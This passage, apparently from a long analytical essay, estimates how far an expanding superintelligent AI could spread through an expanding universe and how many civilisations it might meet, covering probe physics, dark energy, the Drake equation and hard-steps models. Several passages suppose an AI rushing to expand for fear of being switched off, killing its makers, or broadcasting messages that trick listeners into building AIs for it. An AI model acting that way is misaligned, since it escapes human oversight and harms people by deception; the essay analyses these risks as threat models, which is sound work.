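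| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking | Mass at launch | Greatest comoving distance | Bright galaxies in range | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

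The six hours in the title are the time the swarm would need to collect the energy for the fusion probes. The 30-gram replicator looks like the most fanciful part of the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg defend it by pointing to acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into trees that make more acorns. But their conclusion doesn't depend on a replicator that small. With a 500-ton replicator, a rounded-up version of Freitas's, collecting the energy would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

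### What nobody has demonstrated

The plan is consistent with known physics, but every major step is far beyond anything people have done. Nobody has taken a planet apart or built a machine that makes a complete working copy of itself from raw rock. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06 per cent of light speed by falling towards the Sun. Laboratories have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter. The plan also needs machines that work the first time after sitting idle for billions of years, which nobody has had to build before.

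Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. They warn that ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Their own formula suggests this is too pessimistic. Ten times the dust would raise the number of probes needed to reach each of the farthest galaxies from about 31 to about 700 trillion, but 40 probes per target would still be enough to get one through to a tenth of the original distance, about 1.3 billion light years.

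The assumed size of the probes worries me more. The formula gives tolerable losses because Armstrong and Sandberg assume each probe has a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 35-tonne rod of solid uranium that thin would be about 18 kilometres long. A probe with a more practical shape would meet far more dust, and losses rise exponentially with cross-section, so the heavier probes would need very good shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg mention possible shields, such as a light screen flying ahead of the probe, but don't include them in the calculation.

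Work on replication has so far been mostly on paper. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) includes a NASA summer study's concept for a factory on the Moon that could copy itself. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) surveys payloads and means of propulsion, including lightsails and magnetic sails. However, near-term designs for small probes assume that each probe brings its microchips and other complex electronics from home and copies only the rest, so the probes can't keep multiplying once the chips run out.

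An AI that had learned to run chip factories without people would have solved much of the problem, but it would still have to shrink the whole supply chain into something a probe could carry or build. I think a superintelligence could probably do this eventually, since living cells show that complicated self-copying machines can be very small, but calling it "imminent" seems much too strong.

### The limit set by the expansion of space

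Better engineering can't overcome the limit that comes from the expansion of the universe. To derive it, let a(t) be the scale factor, which is the size of space at time t compared with its size today, so a is 1 now and larger in the future. In a short time dt, a probe moving at speed v past the galaxies around it covers a distance v dt. Dividing by a(t) turns this into comoving distance. The total comoving distance that the probe can ever cover, starting today at time t₀, is therefore

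R = ∫ v dt / a(t), taken from t₀ to infinity.

As space stretches, each year of flight adds less comoving distance than the year before. The total can still be infinite if a(t) grows slowly enough. In a universe that contained only matter, a would grow in proportion to t^(2/3), the integral would grow without bound, and a traveller could eventually reach any galaxy. For growth in proportion to tⁿ, the integral converges exactly when n is above 1, which is also when the expansion accelerates. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* says the expansion must become at least exponential for the distance to be finite. This is stricter than the mathematics requires, but our universe meets the condition in the standard model of cosmology.

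In that model, distances between far-apart galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they doubled at that rate from today, light would cover about 8.7 billion light years of comoving distance in the first 12 billion years, then half that in the next 12 billion, with the distance halving every 12 billion years after that. The total would be 17.3 billion light years. The full calculation gives slightly less because matter still affects the expansion today. Ord gets 16.5 billion light years this way, and Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets 16.6 billion.

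An AI that left Earth today at the speed of light could reach only those galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light years. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of observable galaxies within reach is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5 per cent. Ord puts this at roughly 20 billion galaxies out of 400 billion.

The boundary of the reachable universe lies at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light from galaxies there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength on the way to us. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field lie beyond it. Heyl calculated in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* that an accelerating rocket could reach a galaxy at redshift 1.7, but only one at redshift 0.65 if it had to return.

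The reachable region shrinks by about three galaxies a year. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would mean losing about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years would mean losing about 20 per cent. An AI trying to reach as many galaxies as possible would therefore lose almost nothing by spending a thousand years on its chip factories first. It would need some other reason to rush, such as the risk that people would switch it off.

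Distant life would also have a great deal of time left. Light leaving Earth now would take roughly 16 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, to reach a galaxy 10 billion comoving light years away. At any constant speed, a traveller needs about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies it can ever reach, and about 100 billion to reach 99 per cent of them. Many species could evolve and die out from other causes before the AI arrived. So an expanding AI could prevent thinking life from having a future in those places, but it couldn't end such life everywhere at once.

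### Slower probes reach far less

A probe's range is proportional to its speed, provided it keeps up that speed relative to the galaxies it passes. At half of light speed, it gets half as far as light, about 8.25 billion light years, and can reach (1/2)³, or an eighth, of the volume light can. That volume holds about 2.5 billion galaxies, or 0.6 per cent of those we can observe. At 10 per cent of light speed, a probe can reach only a thousandth of the volume light can. Ivliev's cautious backup probes, at 1 per cent, could reach around a millionth, or some 20,000 galaxies. Below about 0.2 per cent, a probe from Earth can't escape the Milky Way's gravity unaided.

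A probe that coasts covers less distance than one that holds its speed, because the expansion of space gradually reduces its momentum. It keeps moving into regions where the galaxies are receding from its starting point, so it passes each new galaxy more slowly than the last. Ord notes that this can cut the distance by as much as half. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures are for coasting probes and use slightly older cosmological values. With those values, light could cover 15.5 billion light years, a probe held at half of light speed could cover 7.7 billion, and their coasting probe covers only 4.0 billion. The coasting probe can therefore reach about 1/56 of the volume that light can, compared with 1/8 for the probe held at half of light speed.

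| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Volume in reach if the probe holds its speed | Volume in reach if it coasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 51% | 12% |
| 99% | 97% | 64% |

*Shares of the volume that light could reach.*

A probe can hold its speed by firing its engine from time to time, or by stopping at a galaxy, building new probes and launching them at full speed. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, imagines probes that scoop up thin gas as they fly and draw power from tiny black holes, which is much more speculative than a fission rocket. Hopping from galaxy to galaxy needs no such engine, but covering 8 billion light years in hops of 50 million would take 160 generations of probes, and any fault or change of goals in one could pass to all its descendants. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launch needs only two or three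 stages, so the sender keeps more control over what arrives but gives up much of its reach.

Control raises a further problem for an AI that wants the whole reachable universe. A colony can send a message home only if enough of the distance that light can ever cover is left after the outward trip. Olson shows that, for expansion at a fraction v of light speed, the farthest colony that can still signal home lies at a distance of

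R₁ = v × R_max / (1 + v),

where R_max is the 16.6 billion light years that light could cover. Close to light speed, R₁ is half the radius of the final territory, so seven-eighths of its volume lies in regions from which nobody at home will ever hear. At half of light speed the silent share is still about 70 per cent.

How far an AI would expand depends on why it expands. Bostrom argued that even an AI with a goal confined to its home planet would want distant resources, for example to build computers that could work out how to serve that goal better. Olson replies that such an AI gains nothing from a colony that can never report back, so it would stop at R₁. If it could travel at nearly light speed, it would leave up to seven-eighths of the reachable volume alone. It would continue to the edge of that volume only if it valued what happened there for its own sake, or if each colony found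 its own reasons to move on. In his 2015 paper, Olson describes an accident that might lead to this wider expansion, in which someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as maximising performance, and the AI finds no reason to stop at the edge of its planet, solar system or galaxy.

A single AI could threaten up to 4.5 per cent of the observable galaxies. A well-controlled expansion by slower probes might reach less than a tenth of that number, even if no other expander blocked it.

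### Would changing dark energy move the limit?

All these distances are based on the assumption that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant as space grows. Cosmologists describe dark energy with a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If that density is constant, w = −1. Since 2025 there has been serious evidence that w may change.

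Much of the evidence that dark energy may not be constant comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI, on a telescope in Arizona. DESI maps millions of galaxies and measures a preferred spacing between them, about 500 million light years today, that dates back to the early universe. Astronomers compare how large this spacing appears at different distances to work out how fast space was expanding at different times. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that in the 2025 result, DESI's data alone differ from constant dark energy by 2.3 standard deviations, or sigma. Adding measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow raises this to 3.1 sigma, and adding exploding stars as well gives between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which catalogue of them the researchers use. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

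Later results are mixed. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported in August that a new result had moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In September, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) covered a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars that favours change. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of another large galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory either. The exploding stars need particular care because errors in measuring their brightness could produce a false change in w, as Turyshev's *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026) works out in detail. DESI's full five-year analysis should come out in 2027.

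If w were a little above −1, the reachable universe would be larger but still finite. With w fixed at −0.9 and Ord's other values unchanged, the integral gives a radius of about 19.4 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion, and a volume about 1.6 times as large. The limit would disappear if w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, because expansion would no longer accelerate in the long run. If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", and an AI would have limited time to expand.

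Measurements of the past don't show which of these will happen. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) uses the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is today's value and wₐ describes how it changes. In the fits that suggest weakening dark energy, wₐ is negative, so the formula makes w climb forever as space expands. With w₀ at −0.8 and wₐ at −0.6, for example, w would pass −1/3 when space had stretched to about 1.8 times its present size. If the formula held indefinitely, the expansion would eventually stop accelerating, which would remove the limit on travel. But researchers chose the formula to describe the past, and there's little reason to trust it tens of billions of years into the future.

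Some of the new data hint at the remote possibility of a "Big Crunch", in which the universe stops expanding and collapses (Schilling, 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). Such a collapse would end all life with or without AI.

Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years is still the best single estimate, though it deserves less confidence than it did in 2021. A larger limit would put more galaxies at risk, but one AI still might not be able to reach everyone. Ord points out that in an endless universe with no limit on travel, any expander would eventually run into others, however rare they were.

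### Signals and vacuum decay

An AI might be able to reach some civilisations with a message instead of a probe. Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, has argued that a civilisation searching for alien messages could receive one that is harmful by design. The message would persuade or trick its recipients into building something that served the sender, such as another AI. It would travel at the speed of light and, unlike a probe, wouldn't need to slow down or survive dust. It also wouldn't need to carry a factory, because the recipients would do the building.

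A signal could reach the full 16.5 billion light years, covering eight times the volume open to a probe held at half of light speed. But it can harm only species that are listening, can understand it and are reckless enough to act on it. It can't harm a species that has language and tools but no radio telescopes, or stop new species from evolving on a world where nobody lives yet. A broadcast also weakens greatly with distance. Signals alone therefore couldn't end all thinking life within reach. An expanding AI would mainly use them to gain distant bases for launching ordinary probes, which would help only if listening civilisations were fairly common.

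In some theories, vacuum decay is possible because the fields that fill empty space aren't in their lowest possible energy state. If something pushed a small region into a lower state, a bubble of altered space could grow at almost the speed of light and destroy all the matter it met. No one could see it coming in time to respond. Within its range, the bubble would end life more completely than any fleet of probes, because it would also kill microbes and prevent life from arising later on lifeless worlds.

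The bubble could not expand past the same horizon either, because Ord's limit applies to any influence that travels no faster than light. More than 95 per cent of the galaxies we can observe would be safe from a bubble that started on Earth today.

In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle accelerator could set off such a bubble. They argued that cosmic rays had already collided at far higher energies than any accelerator could produce, and no bubble had formed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the observer selection effect makes our own survival weak evidence of safety, so they used the age of the Earth instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before disasters had much time to strike, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind strike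 a given place less than about once in a billion years.

Neither argument rules out a superintelligence creating conditions that never occur in nature, and nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. The usual reason for expecting an AI to expand is that it would want more resources. Such an AI would have reason to avoid vacuum decay, which would destroy it and everything it had collected. To trigger vacuum decay, an AI would have to want destruction for its own sake or make a mistake.

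## How many other civilisations there are

Physics sets a fairly firm limit on how far an expanding AI could travel, but nobody knows how many civilisations it would find within that limit. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* lists published estimates for the Milky Way alone that range from 0.0003 civilisations, or about one for every 3,300 galaxies like ours, to 100 million. An expanding AI could destroy other civilisations, but each of them might also build one of its own.

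### Finite or infinite

A single expanding AI could in principle end all civilisations if there are finitely many and all of them lie within its reach. It could not do so in an infinite universe where the average density of civilisations is above zero, however low. If there are n civilisations per unit volume and the AI can reach a finite volume V, it will meet nV civilisations on average, while the rest of space contains infinitely many.

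The same goes for many AIs. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) models self-spreading machines that make the galaxies they reach uninhabitable, and points out that some regions would always remain empty, even if the machines had filled 99.999 per cent of an infinite universe.

Cosmologists measure the curvature of space to look for evidence on whether it is finite. If space curves like the surface of a sphere, but in three dimensions, its volume is finite and a traveller going straight ahead would in principle return to the start. Flat space is infinite in its simplest form. To measure the curvature, cosmologists compare the apparent size of patterns in the Big Bang's afterglow with the size physics predicts. So far the patterns look about as large as they should in flat space.

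The universe could still be finite despite that result. A large enough sphere looks flat up close, as the Earth does to someone standing in a field, so space could curve too slightly for our measurements to detect. Flat space could also be finite if it wraps around, as in a video game where a character leaves the screen on the right and reappears on the left. A clear detection of sphere-like curvature would point to a finite universe, but only if space beyond the visible region curves in the same way.

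Even a finite universe would probably be far too big for a single AI to cover. Suppose curvature made up one part in a thousand of the total in the equation for cosmic expansion. The radius of curvature would be about 14.4 billion light years divided by the square root of 0.001, or roughly 455 billion light years. The whole universe would then have about 100,000 times the volume that light leaving Earth today could ever reach. So even if the number of civilisations is finite, one AI could end them all only if they were all in the small part of the universe it can reach.

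### One expanding AI is enough

The earlier calculation for 100 AIs, each with a 5 per cent chance of spreading, works for any numbers. If N civilisations arise independently, and each has a chance p of producing an expanding AI, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Civilisations (N) | p = 0.01% | p = 1% | p = 1%, but with a 50% chance that something stops every AI |
|---|---|---|---|
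| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.996% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

*Chance of at least one expanding AI.*

When the risk per civilisation, p, is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of civilisations, N. It passes one half when N reaches about 0.7 divided by p, which is about 700,000 civilisations if p is one in a million.

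The last column shows what happens when the outcomes are correlated. They could have a common cause: sound reasoning might lead every AI to stay at home, as Popov argues, or there might be a physical obstacle that no probe can survive. If there is a chance q that such a cause exists, the chance of at least one expanding AI becomes (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)^N], which can't exceed 1 − q however many civilisations there are. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* draws the same distinction for failed searches for aliens, where collecting more observations reduces the effect of mistakes that affect one observation at a time but not of a mistake that affects them all.

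Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose p seems equally likely to be 10 per cent or one in a million, and N = 1,000. The chance that an expanding AI exists is then about 50 per cent, because one almost certainly exists if p is high and almost certainly doesn't if p is low. Putting the average value of p, about 5 per cent, into the formula would wrongly give near certainty.

The strength of the correlation depends on its cause. Kipping reports that Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations of the Fermi paradox that require every civilisation to make the same choice. This is a good objection to the idea that all AIs would prefer to stay at home, but it doesn't apply to a physical obstacle, since all civilisations are subject to the same physics.

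If each civilisation is killed only by its own AI, thinking biological life ends only if every civilisation dies this way. If 1,000 civilisations each had an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would die is only 0.004 per cent. There would have to be some common reason why nobody can build a superintelligence safely.

### The Drake equation

In the equation that Garrett used, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised, N counts only the civilisations that are detectable at any one moment, whereas the N above counted every civilisation that ever arises. Drake multiplied seven factors:

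N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

| Factor | Meaning | Range in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of habitable planets where life begins | Almost 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Share of living planets where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
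| f_c | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The first six factors together give the rate at which civilisations appear, which matters more here than N does. Garrett's estimate of one or two civilisations at a time implies one new civilisation per century, or 100 million in 10 billion years at a steady rate. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of producing an expanding AI, the galaxy should have produced about 100 such AIs by now.

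People usually put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* how badly this can mislead. In their toy example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine unknown factors. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion. With these guesses, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

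But several factors could easily be well below 0.1 at once. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy came out empty 21.45 per cent of the time. Half of the draws give an expected number below about nine. The average is still 100 because a few very crowded galaxies pull it up. Both calculations describe the same toy galaxy, but the first treats the guesses as facts.

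They then applied this to the real equation in two ways. First, they randomly picked a published estimate for each of the seven factors, multiplied the estimates together and repeated this many times. The median was 100 civilisations in the galaxy, but N was below 1 in 30 per cent of the results, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way. In 10 per cent, N was below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe.

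For the second calculation, they used the ranges in the table. For every factor except f_l, they treated each tenfold step within the range as equally likely, so L is as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 years as between 1 million and 10 million. They calculated f_l as 1 − e^(−λVt), where λ is the rate at which life begins per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable chemical mixture on a planet, and t is the time available.

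Sandberg, Drexler and Ord consider the time available for life to begin, t, uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, and the volume in which it could begin, V, uncertain by a factor of at least 10²⁰. The rate λ is even more uncertain, because the chance of assembling a long molecule at random falls exponentially with its length. RNA has four letters, so the chance of getting one particular sequence is about 1 in 10³⁰ for 50 letters and 1 in 10⁹⁰ for 150. Nobody knows how long the first self-copying molecule had to be, or how many different sequences would have worked. They therefore gave the number of times life begins per planet a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

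With these inputs, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Astronomers have detected no other civilisations, and accounting for this raises the chance to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on which observations count as evidence. The reachable universe holds only about a twentieth as many galaxies as the observable one, so the chance that an AI from Earth would find nobody there is slightly higher than 38 per cent before accounting for the lack of detections.

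The estimated chance that we are alone in the observable universe depends almost entirely on uncertainty about the origin of life. It is 32 per cent even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that this uncertainty has a spread of 50 orders of magnitude.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, instead uses a spread of about three orders of magnitude, which lowers the chance of an empty observable universe to 0.13 per cent. He rules out extremely low values because they would require a universe vastly larger than the part we can see, which nobody can test. That is a practical reason to leave them out of a model, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. When he tried lower and wider values, the chance of an empty observable universe rose to about 70 per cent.

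De Visscher also ran the equation separately for AIs. He assumed that a species is less likely to build an AI capable of interstellar communication than to become capable of it itself, but that such AIs usually last much longer, with a median lifetime of a million years against 1,000 for biological civilisations. The two effects nearly cancel out, giving a median of 0.46 biological civilisations and 0.68 AIs per galaxy. In 99.5 per cent of runs, at least one such AI exists in the observable universe. He calls a universe "AI-dominated" whenever AIs are present, whether or not they have harmed anyone, so the term is much less alarming than it sounds.

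### Were the steps to intelligence hard?

The fossil record is another kind of evidence because it shows roughly when the main steps towards intelligence happened on Earth. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) retells an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made from this timing in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years, and Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, it should have appeared on Earth long ago. If it usually takes much longer, most planets become uninhabitable before it appears, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to do so late. Carter preferred the second explanation, which implies that intelligent life is rare.

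A hard step, in his model, is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter compares it to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen. Suppose intelligence needs n hard steps in a fixed order, and step i happens at a low average rate λᵢ. The chance of completing any one of them within a time t is about λᵢt, and the chance of completing all of them in order is about

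P(t) = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The chance therefore grows as tⁿ. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 32 times the chance. On the rare planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the steps are on average evenly spaced, with gaps of T/(n + 1), so the last step comes on average at T × n/(n + 1).

If T is 10 billion years and we arrived after about 5 billion, n is about 1. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives a higher n, because later research suggests that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot in about a billion years. That cuts T to about 6 billion years, and arriving five-sixths of the way through fits n = 5. Carter allows for an n from four to eight, and suggests six if life began on Mars and later reached Earth.

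His six candidate steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and human civilisation. The gaps between the datable steps average about 0.8 billion years, close to the 0.86 billion that a six-step model predicts. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because biologists can choose from many important events and the model allows a lot of random scatter.

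The model also constrains the number of civilisations much less than people often assume, because the rates λᵢ cancel out of the formula for timing. Suppose there are five hard steps and a habitable period of 6 billion years. If each step takes 60 billion years on average, about one planet in 13 million completes all five. If each takes 6 trillion years, about one in 120 quadrillion does. The fossil record on the successful planets would look almost the same in both cases. With 10 billion suitable planets per galaxy, the first case gives about 770 civilisations per galaxy and the second gives one per 12 million galaxies.

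Another difficulty is that we orbit a yellow star, when small red stars last far longer. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has 100,000 times the chance of producing intelligence, so most observers should find themselves near red stars. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) points out that the model makes our Sun an unlikely home unless tidally locked planets, which always keep the same side facing their star, are uninhabitable. Many planets in the habitable zones of red stars would be locked in this way because they orbit so close in. Planets in these zones may also be uninhabitable because the wind from red stars strips away their atmospheres, as research cited by De Visscher suggests.

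Mills and colleagues make a more basic objection, that there may be no hard steps at all. Researchers usually call a step hard because it seems to have happened only once in the history of life. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. For example, biologists long thought that bacteria had become photosynthetic organelles only once, when the ancestors of plants absorbed them more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing separately around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would not know about them.

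A step could also be easy but happen only once because the first lineage to take it blocked the others. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that began afterwards, and oxygen from photosynthesis later destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere didn't reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88 per cent of today's level. If the Earth wasn't suitable for humans until recently, our late arrival doesn't show that our evolution required unlikely events.

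Carter answered an earlier version of the oxygen objection in his 2007 paper. If large animals could evolve only in the last billion years, and the Earth has about a billion habitable years left, then we evolved halfway through a shorter window, and the same formula still gives one or two hard steps. He also finds it more plausible that the oxygen came from a hard step. Sex, for example, may have sped up evolution and produced new kinds of organisms whose buried remains kept carbon from using up the oxygen.

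Mills and colleagues in effect answer the second point by citing models in which oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved. They acknowledge that the rise might instead have been a lucky geological event, in which case a version of the hard-steps model would survive. Their account leaves part of Carter's coincidence unexplained, because there's no obvious reason for an atmosphere to fill with oxygen on about the same timescale as a star ages. They claim only to have found an alternative that astronomers can test, not to have disproved hard steps. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if they are right, and rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

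The challenge has made some researchers more cautious. Kipping's 2026 model leaves out hard steps, partly because he thinks the criticism has weakened earlier work by Hanson that relied on them. The debate makes the number of civilisations more uncertain without clearly raising or lowering the estimate. Without hard steps, the reachable universe could be full of potential victims, but it could also contain many civilisations with a head start of billions of years in building AI.

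### Nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere

In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) set aside the history of life and ask what we should expect if we know almost nothing. They borrow a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone adds an unknown chemical to a long row of beakers of water. The chemical will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any. It would dissolve in about half only if conditions were so close to the tipping point that tiny differences between beakers decided the outcome. Kipping and Lewis argue that life, likewise, probably arises on nearly all similar planets or on hardly any, and that the same reasoning applies to technological civilisations.

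To make this precise, they treat the galaxy as a fixed number of places that a civilisation could occupy. Let F be the share of places that are occupied. Civilisations appear in empty places at a rate b and die out in occupied ones at a rate d. When births and deaths balance, (1 − F) × b = F × d, and therefore

F = x / (1 + x), where x = b/d.

If x is large, nearly every place is occupied, and if x is small, almost none is. If x could be anything from 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰, with each power of ten equally likely, F lies between 1 and 99 per cent in only about 7 per cent of cases. The probability density of F is then proportional to 1/[F(1 − F)], which is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle.

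Kipping and Lewis rule out a galaxy crowded with technological civilisations, because we see no sign of them and the Earth had none for most of its history. That leaves a nearly empty galaxy as the most likely case. Searches for extraterrestrial intelligence typically cover 1,000 to 10,000 stars, so they are likely to succeed only if F falls in the narrow range between about 1 in 10,000 and 1. The argument doesn't apply to simple life, which could still be nearly everywhere.

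The result depends heavily on how we describe the starting conditions. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024), an article about the paper, objects that one can narrow the definition of an "Earth-like planet" until every planet that fits it has life. This is a fair criticism, because the beakers all contain the same water, while planets differ in many ways that could matter. If they vary enough, life could be common on some kinds and absent on others. The assumption that every power of ten is equally likely is also a way of expressing ignorance, and the result can't be more informative than that assumption.

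Even if Kipping and Lewis are right, "nearly nowhere" can still mean a very large number of civilisations. The reachable universe has about 20 billion galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, and one star in 10¹⁵ has a civilisation, then only about one galaxy in 10,000 would contain one. A search would have no realistic hope of finding any, but an expanding AI could reach about two million of them.

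### Victims and rivals

The one-AI route works best when there are some other civilisations but not many. If there are none within reach, an expanding AI can kill only its makers, and if there are a great many, some of them have probably built expanding AIs too. For an AI from Earth to have victims but no likely rivals, the number of other civilisations that ever arise within its reach must be between 1 and about 1/p, where p is the chance that a civilisation builds an expanding AI. If p is 1 per cent, that means between 1 and about 100 civilisations among 20 billion galaxies.

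The uncertainty about the number of other civilisations covers dozens of orders of magnitude, so the number is unlikely to fall between 1 and 100. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives a 14 per cent probability, before accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations, to the range between one civilisation per galaxy and one per 10 billion galaxies. That range covers ten orders of magnitude, which works out at about 1.4 per cent for each. The range from 1 to 100 covers two, so its probability is roughly 3 per cent.

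A smaller p makes the target bigger, but it also makes an AI from Earth less likely to expand if Earth is typical. If p is one in a million, the target covers six orders of magnitude and the probability of hitting it rises to about 8 per cent, but the AI has only a one-in-a-million chance of expanding.

The many-AIs route has the opposite problem, because larger numbers make it hard to explain why nothing has reached us. Kipping calculates how rare expanding machines must be to leave half of space untouched today. Machines that could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at 10 per cent of light speed would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced them. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. So if every galaxy had produced just one civilisation, p would have to be below about one in a million for slow machines,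 or one in a billion for fast ones, to keep more than half of space untouched.

If p is 1 per cent, the limit for slow machines is one civilisation per 10,000 galaxies. Kipping acknowledges that, because of the observer selection effect, our own existence is weaker evidence for these limits than it seems. But if the true numbers are close to the limits, an AI from Earth would be one of many expanders. With one slow expander per million galaxies, about 20,000 would already have set out from the galaxies the AI could otherwise reach.

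## What happens when many civilisations expand

An AI that left Earth for a region where other civilisations had already begun expanding would soon reach occupied territory. That might save distant species from this AI, but it wouldn't help them if the territory belonged to another AI that had killed its own makers. Whether many AIs could together end all thinking biological life depends on how much space they leave unoccupied.

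Researchers have modelled expanding civilisations as spheres that start at random places and grow at a steady speed until they meet. They use the same geometry but disagree about when civilisations can first appear and how much we can learn from the date of our own arrival.

### Olson's growing spheres

Expanders would fill space in much the same way that steam bubbles fill boiling water. Bubbles start at random places, grow, and merge until no liquid is left. Cosmologists have a formula for similar changes in the early universe, and Olson borrowed it in 2015 to describe expanding civilisations:

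g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′], taken from the Big Bang to time t.

- g(t) is the share of space that no expander has reached by time t.
- f(t′) is the rate at which new expanders set out at an earlier time t′, per unit of comoving volume.
- V(t′,t) is the comoving volume that an expander starting at t′ would cover by time t if nobody blocked it. It equals (4π/3) × [∫ v dt″/a(t″)]³, where v is the speed of the frontier, a is the scale factor of space, and the integral runs from t′ to t.

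An expander that set out at time t′ could have reached a given place by now (time t) only if it started within a sphere of volume V(t′,t) around that place. The expected number that set out inside the sphere during a short time dt′ is f × V × dt′. Adding these up over all of history gives X, the average number of frontiers that would have arrived, and the chance that none did is e^(−X). About 37 per cent of space is therefore still untouched if X is 1, and about 5 per cent if X is 3.

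X includes some expanders that could never have existed, because they would have started in space that someone else already held. This causes no error as long as all frontiers move at the same speed, since an imaginary expander that starts inside a real one's territory can never overtake the real frontier. If speeds differ, a fast imaginary expander could overtake a slow real one. For that case, Olson uses longer equations that separately track the space each kind of expander holds.

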